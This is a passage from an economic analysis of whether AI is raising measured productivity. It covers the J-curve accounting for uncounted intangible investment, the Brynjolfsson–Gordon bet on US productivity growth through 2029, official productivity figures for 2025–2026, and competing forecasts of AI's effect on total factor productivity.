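The 15.9% gap is nearly as large as the loss that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson attribute to slower TFP growth after 2004, which they calculate had reached 17.4% of US GDP by the end of 2017. But most of the gap had opened before the slowdown began. It widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year between the end of 2004 and the end of 2017, after widening nearly twice as fast in the previous decade.

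| Average annual TFP growth | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
| Adjusted for uncounted capital | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 points |

The adjustment therefore makes the slowdown larger. In the October 2018 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had written that part of the slowdown might be due to the J-curve. They tested this, reported the result in the 2020 revision, and accepted it. In a November 2022 talk with the same title as the paper, Syverson (2022) answered "No" to the question of whether the J-curve explained the slowdown. He raised the same objection he had made about free digital services, that the error in measured growth had not increased after 2004.

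The calculation assumes that a dollar of software came with the same amount of uncounted capital in every year. If that amount rose after 2004, the adjustment is too small for those years. But for the slowdown to disappear, the gap between true and official TFP would have had to widen by 1.8 points a year after 2004, about six times the estimated rate.

This weakens the 2017 argument in one respect. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had suggested that slow growth might be a sign that firms were investing heavily in a new technology, but they found too little of that investment tied to research, hardware and software at the right time to explain the slowdown. The gains from AI may still be delayed, but then something else must have caused the slowdown, such as the end of the boom in computers and the internet, an explanation Gordon would accept.

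### How far to trust market values

Investors pay for things besides intangible capital, and will pay extra for a firm that faces little competition. The model assumes perfect competition, so if companies that use a lot of software also have market power, it counts part of their expected monopoly profits as capital the economy has built. Investors can also be wrong. The adjustment for software is largest at the end of the 1990s, when it adds as much as 1.25 percentage points to annual TFP growth. The paper's fixed ratio keeps the share prices of those years out of the calculation, but some of the software that firms bought during the dot-com boom may have come with little of lasting value.

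A regression also does not show that buying computers leads firms to build intangible capital, because well-run firms may buy more computers anyway. The authors acknowledged that they were looking for a descriptive relationship rather than a cause, and that their method misses any intangible capital unrelated to recorded assets.

The borrowed ratio for computers is the least certain number. Its standard error is $4, so the 95% confidence interval around $12 is about $4 to $20. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson repeated the calculation with ratios as low as $2. At $2, a dollar of software brings one uncounted dollar instead of nine, and most of the adjustment disappears.

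The 15.9% level is therefore a rough estimate that could easily be several times too high. The finding about the slowdown is much more reliable. A lower fixed ratio shrinks the adjustment in both periods, which moves the adjusted slowdown back towards the official 1.23 points but gives no reason to expect a smaller slowdown than that.

### AI's own contribution

The calculation for AI was separate and more speculative. US GDP grew by 2.17% a year from 2010 to 2017, compared with 2.72% from 2000 to 2007. The difference of 0.55 percentage points was worth $107 billion in 2017. Companies invested between $26 billion and $39 billion in AI in 2016, so each dollar would need to bring between $2.70 and $4.10 of uncounted investment to account for the $107 billion. Given the ratio for computers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this was "not implausible".

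The $107 billion would account for only one year's shortfall. If growth falls short by 0.55 percentage points in each of eight years, output ends up more than 4% lower, and to explain that gap, uncounted investment would have had to reach about $850 billion a year by 2017. That is more than twenty times even the higher estimate of AI investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson recognised that AI spending had been much smaller a few years earlier and could explain little of the shortfall in those years. They concluded that AI's effect on measured productivity was small but growing.

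By 2022 the effect of uncounted AI investment was perhaps becoming noticeable. Speaking in Australia, Syverson made a similar estimate for that country. Firms there were expected to invest $1.9 billion in AI that year, and if each dollar came with five dollars of uncounted investment, Australian GDP was about 0.4% higher than the official figure. He said AI investment before 2020 had probably been too small to affect national totals anywhere.

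### Gordon's case in 2018

Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, restated the pessimistic view. He argued that the digital revolution had matured. Computers and the internet had already transformed offices and shops, and further improvements to them added less to productivity than the first round had between 1996 and 2006. He thought people were still coming up with useful inventions, and noted that the number of patents was still rising.

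He measured growth between years with similar unemployment rates to keep recessions from distorting his comparison. Output per hour in the whole US economy grew 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970, 1.75% from 1970 to 2006 and 0.97% from 2006 to 2016, the slowest decade on record. Slower progress in education explained some of the decline, but far from all of it.

These periods make the decline look smoother than it was. The middle one averages more than two decades of slow growth with the boom that followed, which hides both. Showing the boom separately reveals a revival that few people predicted, and another could follow. A reader who saw only Gordon's three numbers would conclude that growth had been falling for a century and would expect it to keep falling.

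Gordon also argued that slower growth in the number of workers would hold back GDP. GDP growth fell by 1.82 percentage points between his second and third periods, and slower growth in hours worked accounted for 1.04 points of that. The baby boomers were retiring, and the Census Bureau expected the population aged 18 to 64 to grow by only 0.38% a year over the next quarter-century. If hours grew at that rate and productivity growth returned to its 1920–1970 pace, GDP would grow by about 3.2% a year, still half a point less than in those decades. AI could therefore succeed on Brynjolfsson's terms without returning GDP growth to its earlier rate.

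### The bet

Gordon and Brynjolfsson, who moved to Stanford in 2020, then turned their disagreement into a bet on Long Bets, a website for public predictions that the Long Now Foundation has run since 2002. According to Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, Brynjolfsson wins if US private nonfarm business productivity growth averages over 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, and Gordon wins otherwise.

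The wording does not specify labour productivity, but a threshold of 1.8% makes little sense for TFP, which had been growing by 0.4% a year. At 1.8% a year, output per hour would rise by about 19% over the period, compared with 11% at the 1.1% annual rate that Gordon cited for the 2010s.

The bet's $400 stake goes to charity. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace in *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that it was "more of a reputational bet". Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that Long Bets, the site hosting the bet, requires both sides to put up the same amount. The bet therefore shows only that each economist thought he had a better than even chance of winning.

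Brynjolfsson's main reason was AI, which he thought was already speeding up discovery, and he thought the economy was approaching the rising part of the J-curve. The pandemic had also forced firms to adopt remote work, telemedicine and online selling within months, and government stimulus would keep unemployment low, which gives employers a reason to save labour. Gordon replied that 1.8% was out of line with the historical record. McAfee points out in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that growth would have to rise by more than 60% from the previous decade's 1.1% to reach that rate.

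How ambitious the threshold is depends on the growth rate taken as the starting point. Syverson (2026) puts labour productivity growth for the whole economy at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, and a rise of a fifth in that rate would be enough to reach the threshold. Estimates for the same decade can differ this much because they cover different sectors or slightly different years, or because the data were later revised. On either estimate, Brynjolfsson can win without a boom like that of 1995–2004. The threshold matches the ten-year forecast that the Congressional Budget Office made in 2016.

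Gordon has since told Marketplace that AI would raise productivity, but less than electricity or computers had, because it could automate too few of the tasks people do at work. He considered smartphones and apps, which had arrived during twenty years of modest growth, minor compared with trucks replacing horses.

The theory that the gains from AI will be delayed is very hard to refute unless it includes a date. The lags in the chapter's precedents range from seven years for computers inside firms to about thirty for electricity in factories. If growth is still slow after ten or even twenty years, a believer can say that the lag is longer than that. Brynjolfsson gave up that defence for his own forecast when he accepted a deadline of 2029. He expects AI to raise productivity sooner than electricity did, for much the same reasons as McAfee.

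The bet is a better test of the forecast than of the theory behind it. Growth could exceed 1.8% for reasons unrelated to AI. The regression in the 2017 paper, which uses no information about technology, predicts growth of about 2% a year after a slow decade, so on the paper's own evidence Brynjolfsson would be the favourite even if AI had no effect. If Gordon wins, the lag may have been longer than Brynjolfsson expected.

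The two economists will settle the bet with official statistics, which the J-curve can distort. If firms are still rapidly increasing their uncounted investment in AI in the late 2020s, measured growth will be too low, and Brynjolfsson could lose despite being right about true productivity. If firms are instead mostly using what they built earlier, measured growth will be too high, and he could win even if true growth was too slow. To learn whether AI caused any increase, economists would also have to check whether productivity rose most in the firms and industries that used AI most.

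## 2023 to 2026: the argument meets new productivity data

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the productivity gains from AI had become visible. He estimated that US productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. In his view the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", in which firms' earlier efforts begin to produce measurable output.

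The Bureau of Labor Statistics had not yet published full-year productivity figures for 2025, so Brynjolfsson based his estimate on other data. If employment turns out lower than statisticians thought and output does not, productivity must have been higher. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that the bureau had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Brynjolfsson compared this cut of about 403,000 jobs with GDP growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter, in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics*.

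The cut in jobs was too small to matter much by itself. American employers have nearly 160 million people on their payrolls, so 403,000 fewer would raise output per worker by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Most of the estimate depended on strong output, and the 3.7% was still a forecast that economists had made from monthly data.

Brynjolfsson added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth, and that political or monetary shocks could cancel the gains. Most businesses still made little use of AI, though he had found "a small cohort of power users" who automated whole sequences of work. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, was more doubtful. He wrote the same week that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", and that he could not see it in the profit margins of large companies outside the technology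 giants either. He thought a J-curve might or might not explain this.

### The official figures

The first official estimate, published in March in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), supported Brynjolfsson. Labour productivity outside farming had risen by 2.8% between the fourth quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2025, though by August the bureau had lowered this to 2.5%. Brynjolfsson was right that employers had added very little labour, since hours rose by only 0.2%. His inference was weaker on output, because the bureau revised its estimate of annualised business output growth in the fourth quarter from 2.6% in March to 1.3% in August.

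Comparing the whole of 2025 with the whole of 2024 gives a lower figure, 2.1%, because most of the year's gain came between April and September and so raised only part of the annual average. By the same measure, productivity grew 3.0% in 2024. Growth in 2025 was well above the previous decade's average, but it was slower than in 2024, and the improvement had begun in 2024 or earlier.

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity (a year) |
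|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| 2024 (annual average) | 3.0% |
| 2025 (annual average) | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The last row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, published in November 2026. Growth since 2019 has been clearly faster than in the 2010s and equal to the average since 1947. Single quarters vary far more than these long-run averages. Productivity grew at annual rates of 0.8% and 1.4% in the first two quarters of 2026, according to the August estimates, and 3.6% in the third, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

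### The score in the bet

Brynjolfsson is ahead of Gordon. Their bet counts growth from the first quarter of 2020, so the end of 2019 is the natural starting point. The bureau's average of 2.1% a year covers the first six and a half years, and the third quarter of 2026 adds three months at an annual rate of 3.6%:

1.021^6.5 × 1.036^0.25 ≈ 1.155

Output per hour has therefore risen by about 15.5% in six and three-quarter years, or about 2.2% a year, which is above the 1.8% threshold. Rounding in the published average could change the result by about 0.05 percentage points either way, and later revisions could change it more.

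To reach the threshold, output per hour must be 19.5% above its starting level by the end of 2029. That requires a further rise of only 3.5%, or about 1.1% a year, the rate Gordon cited for the 2010s. If growth fell back to its pre-pandemic rate of 1.5%, the average for the decade would be about 1.9%, and Brynjolfsson would still win.

Such a win would be weak evidence about AI, since productivity growth has been very close to the 2% a year that the regression in the 2017 paper predicted.

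### Why productivity growth picked up

Rock and Syverson agree that productivity growth has improved, but they explain it differently. Syverson leaves out the pandemic, when productivity rose sharply and then fell back. He thinks this swing was mostly an illusion caused by changes in who was working and by firms' uneven use of their capacity. He finds growth of about 2.2% a year from mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. Ten years at the faster rate would leave GDP per person about 7% higher than it would otherwise be. The pattern is similar for total factor productivity, so more equipment per worker cannot be the whole explanation.

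Syverson doubts that AI started the improvement. In mid-2022, AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November. Workers were changing jobs more often as the pandemic eased, and people were founding more businesses. Both changes fit the timing better than AI does. He thinks AI may have begun to contribute since then, and that it becomes a more plausible cause as the faster growth continues.

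He also looked for AI's influence by comparing sectors, which provides evidence that the bet cannot. He calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying its own productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. He then compared the change in that contribution from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025 with the share of the sector's firms using AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey, giving larger employers more weight. The contributions of sectors that used more AI had improved more, but the link was weak enough that chance could explain it.

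Retailing accounts for much of the correlation's weakness, because its productivity rose a great deal while it used little AI. Without retailing, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson says that leaving it out puts him on "thin statistical ice", and he is right, because almost any pattern looks stronger without the sector that fits it worst. Retailing also shows that something other than AI was raising productivity. Shops may finally have been getting the full benefit of online selling, which had developed slowly before 2017.

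Even a strong correlation would leave the cause uncertain. The survey measured AI use at the end of the period, so firms that were already improving may have been quicker to adopt AI. The heaviest users are in information, finance and professional services, where employees could also switch most easily to working from home in 2020. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, a bulletin from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, likewise found faster growth in industries that used more AI. But a small group of industries produced most of the national improvement, and differences in AI use explained little of it.

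Rock gives AI more credit. McAfee reports in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that Rock attributes the gains now in the statistics to the machine learning of the 2010s, the technology that the 2017 paper was about. A lag of about ten years would fit that paper's argument and answer Syverson's point about timing. The size of the gains is harder to reconcile with the amount invested. Four years of growth at 2.2% instead of 1.5% raise output by about 2.8%, worth more than $800 billion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion. Companies invested at most $39 billion in AI in 2016. Even if each of those dollars came with several dollars of complementary investment, machine learning would have needed extraordinary returns to produce the whole improvement, although it could have produced part of it.

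Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, come closest to Syverson's view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the improvement mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. They expect large and lasting effects later. Because they focus on generative AI, their conclusion does not rule out Rock's explanation.

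By then, AI had affected the economy mainly through spending on data centres, which raises GDP during construction whether or not the firms that later rent the computers become more productive. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed tracking growth from investment in AI separately from growth from using it, and found only limited signs of the latter. In February, Slok had looked for AI in the inflation figures without finding it. Carollo and colleagues later found that demand from data centres had raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to increase overall inflation, whereas a productivity boom should eventually lower prices.

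If Brynjolfsson is right that the economy is in the "harvest phase", part of the improvement he welcomed is an error in the statistics, because measured growth is too high in the later part of the J-curve. The boom in data centres does not show which phase the economy is in, because statisticians already count data centres as investment. Syverson thinks it is too early to say.

### Losses during adjustment

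The J-curve in the national statistics is an accounting error, but a firm that adopts AI can also suffer a real loss. Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes 1,000 parts a week. If five workers spend a week redesigning the production line, output falls to 950 parts. The factory has gained a better design, which its accounts leave out, so its true productivity may not have fallen. If instead all 100 workers keep making parts but a new AI inspection system wrongly rejects 50 parts, output also falls to 950, and the factory gains nothing in return except perhaps some experience. Both weeks look the same in the official figures, but the correction that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson proposed applies only to the first.

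In 2025, Kristina McElheran, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues published a study of real losses, using Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Factories that began using AI in production became less productive and less profitable at first. They also accumulated more half-finished goods, which suggests that AI disrupted production and that missing entries in the accounts don't fully explain the losses. Older firms did worst, partly because some of them abandoned management routines that had served them well. Henderson's research on established firms gives reason to expect this.

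Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later, which gives the pattern its J shape. But the comparison includes only factories that survived. If some closed because their AI projects failed, the survivors' gains overstate what a typical adopter could expect. The study also concerns industrial AI from before ChatGPT. Giving office staff a chatbot doesn't disrupt an assembly line, so an office's early losses may be smaller.

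### What executives report

The broadest evidence on firms comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly through panels run by central banks. Staff on the American and British panels confirm respondents' identities by telephone and do not pay them, which removes an incentive for impostors to take part.

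Of these firms, 69% used AI. Yet 89% of the executives said it had made no difference to their firm's labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said the same of employment. (An earlier abstract of the paper gave the share reporting no effect as "over 80%", which is why accounts of the study differ.) A Census Bureau survey found much lower use, with only 18% of American businesses using AI in December 2025. Surveys differ in their questions and respondents, so a firm where one manager drafts letters with a chatbot may count as a user in one survey and not in another.

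If the executives are right, AI can hardly have caused the whole American improvement. Annual growth that is 0.7 percentage points faster for three years raises productivity by about 2.1%. If only 11% of firms had experienced any effect and these were of average size, each would have needed a gain of about 19% to produce that increase, more than the 14% that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured among customer-support agents alone. This calculation is rough, because the 11% covers four countries, not just the United States, and a few very large firms could account for much of the total gain. Executives may also miss small gains, such as half a percent from an AI system, because the survey defined productivity as sales per employee, which changes for many reasons.

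The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the following three years and to reduce employment by 0.7%. Those in the United States expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75 points a year, which would match the improvement since 2022. They expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75%, so they were mostly predicting that firms already using AI, which had so far gained almost nothing from it, would learn to use it better.

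The executives' forecast is the 2017 argument applied to their own firms, and it runs to the end of 2028. Executives know their own plans better than outside forecasters do, but these executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week themselves, and they answered when newspapers were full of stories about it. Employees in the United States disagreed with them about jobs, expecting AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

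### Acemoglu's low forecast

Few economists now argue that AI does not work. The view that hopes for it are false survives in a narrower form, in which AI works well but on too few tasks to change the economy much. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known version of this case in 2024, forecasting that AI would raise US TFP by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. In the same year Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and arrived at 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the numbers behind both:

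TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks AI could do × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of the value

The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, by which a small saving in one activity raises the economy's productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson reasoned in much the same way about drivers and call centres in 2017. The last column below shows what Acemoglu would have forecast if he had replaced only one of his inputs with Aghion and Bunel's value.

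| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's forecast with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could do | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three between the two forecasts, but the formula multiplies the inputs together, so the results differ by a factor of ten. The number of tasks AI could do accounts for almost half of the gap (on a logarithmic scale), and the share of those tasks worth automating accounts for another third. The cost saving, which experiments on individual workers measure, accounts for much less of the gap. More studies like the one on customer support would therefore do little to settle the disagreement.

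Acemoglu's inputs date from 2024. AI can do many more tasks now, which should raise the first input, and falling prices should raise the second. In a newer paper, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues reflect the uncertainty with three scenarios, in which TFP gains are 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over the six years to 2030. The lowest is still about as pessimistic as Acemoglu's estimate, though it reaches his ten-year total in six years.

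National statistics cannot yet show whose forecast is closer. Acemoglu's amounts to an extra 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year, which is too small to detect in data where the estimate for a single year was revised by 0.3 points between March and August. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year would be detectable. It is about the size of the improvement since 2022, but that improvement began before the technology they were writing about had spread.

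The formula also treats AI only as a cheaper way of doing existing tasks. It leaves out the inventions that AI might make possible, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson considered the most important feature of a general-purpose technology. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research, and they cite its use in studying proteins, writing the software for newer AI systems, and resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If such discoveries led to many new products, Acemoglu's forecast would be too low even if AI took over few existing tasks.
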